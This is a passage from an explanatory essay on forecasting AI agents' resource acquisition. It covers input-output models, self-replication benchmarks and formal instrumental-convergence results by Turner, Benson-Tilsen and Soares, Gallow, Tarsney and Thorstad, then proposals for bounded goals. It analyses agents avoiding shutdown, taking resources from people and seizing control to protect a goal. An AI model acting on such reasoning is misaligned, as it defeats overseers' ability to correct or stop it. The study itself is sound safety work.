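A = [0.1 0.3; 0.2 0.1] and (I − A)⁻¹ = [1.2 0.4; 0.27 1.2],

where a semicolon separates the rows and 0.27 is a rounded figure. The right-hand column of the inverse gives the total requirements for one machine, which are 0.4 units of electricity and 1.2 machines.

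It is also possible to follow the requirements back one round at a time:

| Round | Electricity | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| The machines the agent wants | 0 | 100 |
| Inputs for those | 30 | 10 |
| Inputs for the inputs | 6 | 7 |
| One round further back | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| All earlier rounds | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40 | 120 |

A forecaster who counted only the direct inputs would predict 30 units of electricity and 10 extra machines, missing a quarter of the electricity and half of the extra machines.

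The rounds shrink only if the economy produces more than it consumes. If a unit of electricity used three machines instead of 0.2, the rounds would grow, and no amount of production would leave a machine for the agent. The OpenLife agents had a simpler version of this problem. They spent more on staying active than they earned, so running longer increased their losses.

The basic formula also treats machines as if production used them up, like fuel. Real machines last for years but must be built before production starts. More elaborate versions of the model therefore track the stock of equipment and how long it takes to build, which matters to a forecaster who wants to know when an agent will start building as well as how much it will build.

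### A toaster from raw materials

The designer Thomas Thwaites followed one such chain back when, as a student at the Royal College of Art in London, he tried to make an electric toaster from scratch. He began by taking apart one that cost about £4. The Marginalian (2011) reports that it had 404 parts, and Gizmodo's *$5 Homemade Toaster Teaches the Value of Walmart* gives the number of different materials as 100.

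Thwaites spent nine months on the project, travelling to mines around Britain for his raw materials. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, the finished toaster cost him £1,187.54, roughly 300 times the price of the original, and he described it as a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the one in the shop.

Input-output analysis would not have predicted that bill. The formula assumes that one toaster requires exactly a millionth of the inputs for a million toasters. A shop toaster uses a tiny fraction of the capacity of a mine and a steelworks, but nobody can build just that fraction. An agent that can buy things shares the cost of these facilities with other buyers. If it cannot trade, or prefers not to depend on anyone, even a very modest goal may require it to set up whole industries on a small, inefficient scale.

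Thwaites knew from the start that he would need iron, but he misjudged how hard it would be to make. In Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he recalls assuming that smelting would be easy because people have done it for thousands of years. He finally smelted the iron in a microwave oven, after trying different crucibles and charcoal mixtures. So the toaster he meant to build from scratch also depended on the microwave and everything that had gone into making it.

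### Substitutes and missing steps

Thwaites used five materials (iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica) instead of 100, because he needed something that would count as a toaster, not an exact replica. A list of the materials in an existing toaster can therefore easily overstate what a new one requires.

Leontief's formula has the same weakness, since it fixes the proportions of every input. If electricity became scarce, the formula would still assign 0.3 units of it to each machine, while a real manufacturer would look for a process that used less. Halving that figure to 0.15 would cut the electricity needed for the agent's 100 machines from 40 units to about 19. Official tables also take time to compile, and the most detailed often appear five to seven years after the period they describe. An optimizer that is good at inventing more efficient processes will make such a table out of date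 even sooner.

Expert lists of capabilities can go out of date too. The first item in RepliBench is obtaining model weights, but *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that some agents consist of a few text files and a program that sends requests to a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files without the weights, but it depends more on outside resources. The OpenLife agents used the same sort of software, and most of them ran on commercial models, so the resource they lacked was money to keep using somebody else's weights.

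Zhou and Freeman's experiments weaken the case for another apparent requirement, access to a datacentre. The pair predict that small models able to replicate on cheap household devices may arrive soon after the end of 2026. Such a model would not need to rent computers, so it might never face the identity check that every model in RepliBench failed.

Different experts also draw up different lists. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the risk of self-replication into the environment, the source of the threat and the agent's capabilities, while the Institute's four headings all concern capabilities. Treating the environment separately makes it easier to notice that a requirement may vary from place to place, as money did in the workshop when the ore ran out. But neither list can include a step that no expert has thought of.

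Some of these steps become apparent only when agents start work. One OpenLife agent, liv, accepted an access key from a stranger's email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. The agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact and warning one another about scams. They later built a system in which established agents vouched for others by signing records of their memories. The researchers had planned for memory and a budget, but the agents had to develop their own ways of deciding whom to trust.

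Experts can list the requirements correctly and still omit something that agents use. Few experts would have listed a message board among the things an AI agent needs to pass a cybersecurity test, though about 1,200 agents were using one in July 2026. The board was useful but not necessary, because an agent could attempt the test without it.

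## What is useful for almost any goal

A forecaster can look for landmarks only when the goal is known. Often nobody knows the goal, or the forecaster knows only what kind of goal it is. The forecaster can still ask which positions would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and how likely an agent is to seek them.

### Bottlenecks

Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For example, a robot might be in a building with two rooms of ten squares each, joined by a doorway that takes up one more square. The robot starts in the left-hand room, and its reward is on one of the other 20 squares. If each is equally likely, the robot has a 55% chance of having to go to the doorway, because 11 of the 20 squares are there or beyond it. It seldom has to cross any particular square in the middle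 of a room, because it can go around it.

The doorway is a landmark for 11 of the 20 possible goals. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a place a bottleneck state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) credits Menache and colleagues (2002) with a method that identifies bottleneck states and steers the agent towards them. One way to find a bottleneck is to treat the building as a network of pipes and look for the narrowest point between two large areas. Once a robot has learned to reach the doorway, it can reuse that skill for every goal in the far room.

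Bottlenecks show where an agent will probably pass, but not what it would want to keep. The robot has no further use for the doorway once it is through, whereas an agent with money or a computer can keep using either for new purposes.

### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. Each reward function represents one possible goal. The power of a state is then

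POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the state whose power we want to measure.
- R is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution D, which represents what the forecaster believes about the agent's goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1.
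- V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting from s could expect if it chose its actions perfectly for R.
- E is the average over all the reward functions in D, weighted by their probabilities.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. For example, a reward of 1 on every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1.

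### One end state or three

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to an end state, A, where it stays for good. Right leads to a hub, from which it must go on to X, Y or Z and stay there. The four end states have independent rewards, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

An agent at A gets A's reward, which averages 1/2, so A has a POWER of 1/2. An agent at the hub can pick the best of three rewards. The chance that all three are below some number x is x³, so the best one averages 1 minus the area under x³ between 0 and 1. The hub's POWER is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. With n end states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so a second option raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, but a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91.

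An agent that cares only about the long run will go wherever the highest of the four rewards is. Each end state is equally likely to have it, and three of them are behind the hub, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

Impatience changes this result because the route through the hub takes an extra step. If the hub gives no reward, going right is better only when γ times the best reward behind the hub is greater than the reward at A. This happens with probability 3γ/4, which is 67.5% when γ is 0.9 and 37.5% when γ is 0.5. The hub's POWER is 3/4 in both cases, so an agent can gain POWER by going right even when going left is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that seeking POWER is sometimes a detour.

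### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. This lets them avoid assuming that an agent's rewards are independent and uniform, an assumption nobody has much reason to make.

Suppose the reward is 4 at A, 3 at X, 2 at Y and 1 at Z. A patient agent goes left to A. If we swap the rewards at A and X, it goes right to the hub. The same swap turns every reward function that sends the agent to A into one that sends it to the hub, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So at least as many reward functions send the agent to the hub as to A. The four rewards can be distributed in 24 ways, with the 4 at A in six of them and behind the hub in the other 18.

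Turner and colleagues say that a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards support it as oppose it. They proved that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward functions if the first state's options include a copy of the second's, perhaps with the states relabelled. They also proved that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favour the side of a fork with more places to end up, again provided the larger set includes a copy of the smaller.

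This matters most for shutdown, which modellers usually represent as one end state with no way out. An agent that avoids it keeps many more options. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches only the "game over" screen, while one who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's scoring system. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

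### What knowing the goal changes

If the forecaster learns that the reward is 1 at A and 0 at the other end states, the agent will certainly go left. Even partial knowledge can reverse the prediction. Suppose the forecaster learns only that the reward at A is 0.9. Going right is then optimal only if at least one of the other three rewards is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, down from 75% before the forecaster learned A's reward.

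This information can be included in the formula through D. When D contains only the reward function that gives a reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, A has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point out that even the shutdown state has maximal POWER if the agent wants only to be shut down.

A forecaster who knows that the agent wants paperclips would therefore do better to average over versions of that goal than to treat all rewards as equally likely. The versions could vary in how many paperclips the agent wants, such as ten or a million, and in whether it wants them today or eventually. Money might be very useful for getting a million paperclips but almost useless for getting ten.

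### Optimal agents and trained agents

These theorems all concern optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that no other rule could improve on. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they perform better than people. The theorems also assume that the agent can see the complete state of its world, which real agents seldom can. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but left the question for later work.

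Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent picks at random between the two best end states. A is among the best two in half of all arrangements, and the agent then chooses it half the time, so the agent goes right in three-quarters of cases, as the optimal agent did. An agent that always turns left out of habit is not retargetable, so the counting argument does not apply to it.

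In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argues that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable, since developers want to train the same system for different tasks. He also describes a lower bound on the tendency to seek power, and this bound rises as more power is at stake. Neither claim establishes which goals a particular training process will produce. Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to think in terms of optimal policies at all. He still found the theorems informative about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with. Those goals may differ from the rewards its developers used to train it.

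### Regions an agent does not care about

POWER measures options in general and does not single out resources such as energy or land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which resources are explicit. They divided the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes some or all of its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The value of the final result is

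U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value that the agent places on it.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. It would act there only to get resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and never leaves the agent with fewer, even if it needs some to start. They compare it to solar panels, which take energy to make but eventually generate at least that much.

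They proved three theorems about such regions:

- Suppose that an optimal strategy leaves the agent enough spare resources for a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The agent might leave the region alone, but its goal gives it no reason to.
- If those resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal strategy takes some.
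- The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Suppose people live in one region, and the difference between its best and worst states is worth 5 points to the agent. If resources from this region would add 8 points elsewhere, the agent will take some. If they would add only 3, the theorem does not determine what it will do. A little concern for people is therefore not enough to protect them if the agent has enough to gain from using their region's resources elsewhere.

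The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, which might be the output of one solar panel. A stronger conclusion comes from an example called the Bit Universe, where every region is a row of 0s, 1s and Xs. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which leaves a useless X and gives it one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions contain enough 0s, it burns everything in that region except perhaps one bit. If it cares about the region, it burns bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains, so the original arrangement is lost in both cases.

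That example depends on the agent having a lot left to do. If there were only one 0 elsewhere, one unit of energy would complete the job, and burning anything else would gain the agent nothing. The model also counts only the final state, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine could take resources from both the Earth and space. They are replying to critics who argued that it would leave people alone because space contains far more energy. Those critics would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would use more than it gained, and sunlight alone delivers around ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking would, so whether machines would trade with people, as other critics expected, depends on how strong the agent is compared with everybody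 else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent the agent's survival. They could add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region changes, but they describe such solutions as somewhat ad hoc.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis on a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every way the world could turn out has the same expected value for her, and how much she values one is independent of how much she values the others. If she makes only one choice, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one would bring her a fortune.

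Biases appear when there are more options or later choices. Gallow finds three:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, which tends to be middling, while a certain outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad. The best option on the menu is therefore more likely to be a certain one.
- In many decisions, she tends to keep her present desires.
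- She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. If someone offers her a different prize every day until she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because she is unlikely to prefer that prize to all the later ones.

The last of these biases is the same effect that favoured the hub. But none of them guarantees what Sia will do. If her desires can also depend on which act she performs, the chance that she chooses any given act is at least 25% when she has three options and at least 12.5% when she has four.

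A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. All else being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because only playing can lead to more choices.

Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. For the same reason, an agent whose only goal is to fetch milk as quickly as possible would not stop to gather resources.

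A defender of the thesis could answer that there are more plans that begin by gaining power, because power leads to more choices. Gallow accepts that this creates a bias toward those plans, but replies that they also leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them. He has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Another possible answer is that Gallow considers the wrong goals. *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, a reference website, states the thesis in terms of goals with compact descriptions, such as making paperclips or keeping a button pressed. If every possible world gets a random value, most of the resulting desires would take an enormous amount of text to write down. The goals people give AI agents are usually short, so evidence about random desires may have little bearing on them. However, this answer narrows the thesis, and a defender still has to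 show that short goals favour gathering resources.

The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Positions that nobody can rank

In Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general version of the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are random, but they need not be independent or uniform. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, and Tarsney compares four ways of defining "wider":

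| Position 1 has more power if it offers | An agent with random utilities is |
|---|---|
| everything position 2 offers, and more | more likely to choose position 1 |
| an improvement on position 2 in every direction | almost certain to choose position 1 |
| everything position 2 offers after we relabel the outcomes, and more | at least as likely to choose position 1 |
| an improvement in every direction after we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose position 1 |

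An agent usually has more power alive than dead by the definition in the top row, since a living agent can still choose to do nothing. Free information never reduces its options, because it can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power might improve its options in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the way free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but have consequences, because an agent that values a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. Suppose an agent can have an outcome worth 0.5, or try for a position from which it can get 0.8, with a chance p of ending up with 0 instead. Trying is better if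 0.8 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.5, so the agent will accept any risk below 37.5%.

Many pairs of positions cannot be compared by any of the four definitions, and Tarsney proved that no definition could rank every pair and still predict what random agents are likely to choose. His proof uses two positions. In one, which we can call the veto, the agent rules out one outcome and the rest are equally likely. In the other, the boost, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

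| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, nine worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto to avoid the one thing it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants the boost. A forecaster who does not know which kind is more common cannot say which position a random agent is likely to choose.

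POWER gives every position a number, but only after the forecaster has chosen a distribution of goals. With ten independent, uniform rewards, the boost has an average value of about 0.57 and the veto about 0.55. A forecaster who used those figures to predict how a population of easily pleased agents would behave would be wrong about nearly all of them.

The problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, though an agent may still decline to seek it if its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. The thesis should therefore be more predictive for a machine that could take over the planet than for one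 that has to coexist with many others of similar power.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They start to compete for power only when they want different things and stop deferring to one another.

### Helpful, pursued and catastrophic

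Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

1. Some means would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means.
3. They are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Each claim needs more support than the one before. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about helpfulness requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals. He works for a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people who want money or influence try to take over the world.

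The theorem about regions that an agent partly cares about helps show where this disagreement lies. In its terms, Thorstad refuses to rob the bank because his concern for others outweighs what he could gain. A defender of the catastrophic claim has to argue that an AI agent's concern for people would be smaller than its available gains, which could be much larger than the contents of a bank.

Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behavior by counting its options. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state contains a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states with independent, uniform rewards and the rest of the world has three possible end states, a patient agent will prefer Dreamland with probability 97%. The reasoning that predicts resistance to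 shutdown therefore implies that the agent should enter Dreamland.

If agents really would do that, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would regard 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and it is less clear why having only one shutdown state should matter. A forecaster could choose a D in which all the sheep-counting states have the same reward. Dreamland would then count as one option out of four, and the probability of entering it would fall to 25%. But choosing that D requires knowing which differences matter to the agent, and the symmetry argument was supposed to work without such knowledge.

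Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal would make it act differently. He would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes would increase the number of rearrangements that make him a criminal without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

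Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore largely about training. The number of dangerous goals matters a great deal if small changes in training could give an agent very different goals, but much less if training reliably produces something close to the intended goal.

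Thorstad thinks language models are evidence for the more optimistic view. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but only weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the tools to act. Researchers have since measured that behaviour directly.

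## How much an agent builds and when it stops

Money and computing power help with almost any goal, but an agent that wants ten paperclips should need far less of both than one that wants as many as possible. Even so, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a small, fixed target may not keep an optimizer from covering the planet in factories, because an agent that has made all its paperclips can keep building to become more certain that it has made them.

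### The argument for never stopping

Bostrom imagined an order for exactly one million paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12* retells the argument with ten. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility is 1 if it succeeds in making ten paperclips and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility is simply its probability of success.
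2. The agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false.
3. It can always do something to reduce the remaining doubt, such as counting again with better equipment.
4. Doing so costs it nothing that it cares about.
5. Continuing therefore always has a higher expected utility than stopping, so the agent never stops.

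Bostrom hedged the conclusion, writing that the agent would "quite possibly always" expect more from continuing than from halting.

Recounting the paperclips does not change how many there are, so the third step helps the agent only if it would act on a bad result, such as by replacing a missing clip. If the order is for at least ten paperclips, the agent can also make itself more likely to fill it by producing spares.

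### Working out when to stop

Suppose that the agent has made its ten paperclips, and there is a 0.01 chance that something is wrong with the batch. Each check finds and repairs nine-tenths of the remaining problems, which divides that chance by ten. But each check also carries a small risk, c, of spoiling a good batch, perhaps because a robot arm drops a clip down a drain. After n checks, the chance of failure is approximately

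0.01 × 10⁻ⁿ + nc.

If c is one in a million, the chances of failure, in millionths, are:

| Checks | From the original error | From the checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

The fourth check removes nine millionths of doubt and adds one millionth of risk, so it is worth making. A fifth would remove only 0.9 millionths of doubt and add another millionth of risk, so the agent stops after four.

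More generally, the nth check is worthwhile if 0.09 × 10⁻ⁿ is greater than c. The agent makes seven checks if c is one in a billion and ten if c is one in a trillion. If c is zero, every check is worthwhile, however little it adds, and the agent never stops.

Ten checks could require a lot of equipment, because the agent would need different instruments and the later ones might have to be much more elaborate. A fault in a camera could mislead the agent every time it looked, so using the same camera ten times would not keep dividing the error by ten. If every check took ten times as much equipment as the one before, four checks would take 1,111 times as much as the first alone, and ten would take more than a billion times as much.

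A real program might also stop because of rounding. Software commonly stores numbers in a 64-bit format that cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1. An agent that stored its chance of success this way would see no benefit in a sixteenth check. If it stored its chance of failure instead, it could continue for more than 300 checks.

### Where a cost could come from

The risk c is the extra risk of checking, compared with leaving the paperclips alone. If the goal requires the paperclips to keep existing, leaving them alone is also risky, since they could rust or somebody could steal them. The agent then has a reason to build a vault, even if it is quite sure of the count.

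If a goal only requires ten paperclips to exist at some moment, the agent has no reason to guard them afterwards. No later accident can change the fact that they existed, so a check can't spoil the result and c is zero. Yudkowsky describes an agent that has no further reason to survive because no later event can undo its success. That agent must therefore also be certain that it has succeeded.

An agent can also stop checking because of something else it wants. Suppose it slightly dislikes using electricity, and each check uses enough to offset a millionth of the value of success. It will stop after four checks, as it did when c was one in a million. With a fixed target, the benefit of each further check shrinks until even a tiny drawback outweighs it. This doesn't happen to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, since the next million may be worth as much to it as the previous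 million.

Still, a tiny downside stops the agent only when the remaining benefit is smaller. The first check is worth 0.009, so an agent that valued a village at 0.001 would demolish the village if that were the only way to make the check.

Having several goals does not necessarily limit how much an agent builds. An agent that wants ten paperclips and a genuine Stradivarius has a better use for its effort than recounting paperclips while it is looking for the violin. Once it has one, though, it can start checking whether the violin is genuine. A competing goal limits building only if building would interfere with it, as it would with preserving a forest.

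Gallow reports that people have argued to him that costs matter less to a superintelligent agent. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say an agent's costs are low without assuming something about its desires. His reply works well for the forest, since being clever doesn't make an agent value the forest less, but it works less well for the risk of dropping a paperclip, which a more skilful agent could reduce.

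### Milk as soon as possible

If Gallow's agent Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would not stop to gather resources, because that would delay the delivery.

One might reply that this applies only before the delivery. Once Sia has left the milk on the doorstep, she has nothing more urgent to do, so she might turn the Earth into computers to confirm that she delivered it.

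This reply also assumes that Sia loses nothing by checking. The words "as soon as possible" make it less persuasive, because the benefit of correcting a mistake shrinks while she investigates. Suppose the value of a delivery halves with every hour it takes, and there is a 1% chance that she went to the wrong house. After a day, a correct delivery would be worth only 2⁻²⁴ as much, so even a perfect check could gain her only 0.01 × 2⁻²⁴, or about six ten-billionths, of the value of an immediate delivery. Sia might well ring the doorbell to check. But she would start turning the Earth into computers only if she cared about nothing else, since their answer would be almost worthless to her by the time they were ready.

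### Limits on amount and time

The benefit of checking Sia's delivery shrinks but never reaches zero. A fixed deadline can make it zero, which suggests limiting a goal in both amount and time, as in "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" or "make a million paperclips today".

A time limit alone is not enough to prevent large-scale building. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and starts with one machine, which can either make 1,000 paperclips or build a copy of itself each day. The copies can do the same. If the agent has one day, it should make paperclips, because a copy would be ready too late to use. If it has 30 days, an optimal plan is to build machines for 28 days, reaching about 268 million, and then make paperclips for two. The short time horizons that *Superintelligence 12* suggests therefore have to be short compared with the time the infrastructure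 takes to make up for the paperclips lost while building it.

Limiting both the amount and the time works better. If the agent has until midnight to make ten paperclips, nothing it does after midnight can affect the result, so it has no reason to keep checking. Before midnight, it still has a reason to spend every free hour on further checks, using every available instrument.

The agent could also doubt that the deadline has passed, because its clock may be wrong. As long as it thinks there is any chance that midnight hasn't come, another check still has some expected value. An agent that loses nothing by checking would therefore keep checking, for the same reason that it kept counting paperclips. The deadline is much more useful when checking even slightly reduces the agent's utility, because the agent will then stop once it is fairly sure that midnight has passed.

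When the agent stops caring, it has no reason to clean up. It is indifferent to whether the machines it built are still running, unless the goal also requires it to switch them off.

### A goal that repeats

Another proposal is to make the limited goal repeat, as in "make exactly ten million paperclips every year". Seizing the planet to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people into fighting back, or cause a disaster that stops production next year. After thousands of recounts, those risks would surely be larger than the remaining chance of a miscount, so the agent should start next year's batch instead of seizing the planet.

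This gives the agent a reason to stop recounting, but also a reason to protect the factory for as long as the goal continues. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will close the factory for good. The agent can expect about 100 more years of production. If taking control of the local government would cut the risk to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000. The attempt would be worthwhile to the agent even with an 89% chance of failing and ending production immediately, since 11% of 1,000 years is 110, which is more than the 100 it could expect otherwise.

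If the order ran for only five years, the agent would accept no more than about a 3% chance of failure, because closure is unlikely in such a short time anyway. A repeating goal is therefore safer if it has an end date.

### Limiting the means

Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggested restricting what the agent may use, for example by giving it a fixed amount of energy or forbidding it to touch anything outside a certain area. With an energy limit, the agent might still use all of its energy on checking, but the people who set the limit would know in advance the most it could use.

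It is hard to decide whose energy counts. If the budget covers only the agent's own machines, the agent can pay a steelworks to do the job. The reader who proposed the energy limit wanted it to include all activity under the agent's control, but it is unclear whether that includes a steelworks that accepts the agent's orders.

Another reader proposed the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. This reader argued that an AI that could understand "make ten paperclips" could also understand the rest. That may be true, but an AI can understand an instruction without having it as a goal, and training has to produce the goal.

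### Satisficing

Other proposals change how the agent chooses. An optimizer looks for the best action, while a satisficer accepts any action that is good enough. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* points out that, according to the economist Herbert Simon, people usually satisfice. Someone buying a kettle, for example, looks at a few and picks one that seems fine.

If the agent needs only a 95% chance of having ten paperclips, it can stop as soon as it has made them, because its chance is then already 99%. If it needs 99.5%, it has to check once. The required chance has to be realistic, though, because if the agent can reach 99.99999% only by rebuilding the local steel industry, every acceptable plan includes doing so.

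The main objection is that a satisficer does not have to choose a modest plan. Seizing the steelworks also gives a more than 95% chance of ten paperclips, so it is as acceptable as bending some wire. Building a second agent that maximises the chance of success and never stops is equally acceptable. The satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it considers the plans, and that order may be unknown.

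Designers could tell the agent to choose whichever acceptable plan uses the fewest resources and does the least harm. The agent would then be optimizing again, and it would ignore any resource or harm they forgot to list. If they list money but forget other people's property, stealing the wire would score better than buying it.

### Quantilizing

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizing, in which designers start with a set of plans they consider fairly safe, such as those ordinary human workers might try. The agent ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%.

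With this rule, the agent is at most 100 times as likely as the human workers to choose any particular plan. If one in a million of their plans would be catastrophic, the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic one. An optimizer has no such limit, because it would choose the catastrophic plan every time if that plan ranked highest. A forecaster can also expect a quantilizer to build roughly the sort of infrastructure that competent people build.

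The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. Suppose only one human attempt in a billion would prove a famous conjecture. An agent choosing from the best 1% of attempts would succeed at most once in ten million tries. To have a good chance, it would need to choose from roughly the best billionth, which could make it up to a billion times as likely as a human worker to choose any particular plan. The guarantee would then offer no protection against a catastrophic plan that one worker in a million would try.

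Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The designers must also be right that the original collection of plans is fairly safe, which is hard to judge for a task that no human has ever done.

### What AI systems used in 2026

In 2026, AI systems helped solve the very problem in Bostrom's story about the machine that turns the solar system into computers, along with another of comparable fame. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Anthropic has published an account of an earlier, unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in which its model Claude found a new partial result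 instead. The scale of the work varied enormously:

| Result | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | about 88 hours |
| Breakdown of the related Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours |
| Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | about 60 | a day and a half, after a first attempt failed |

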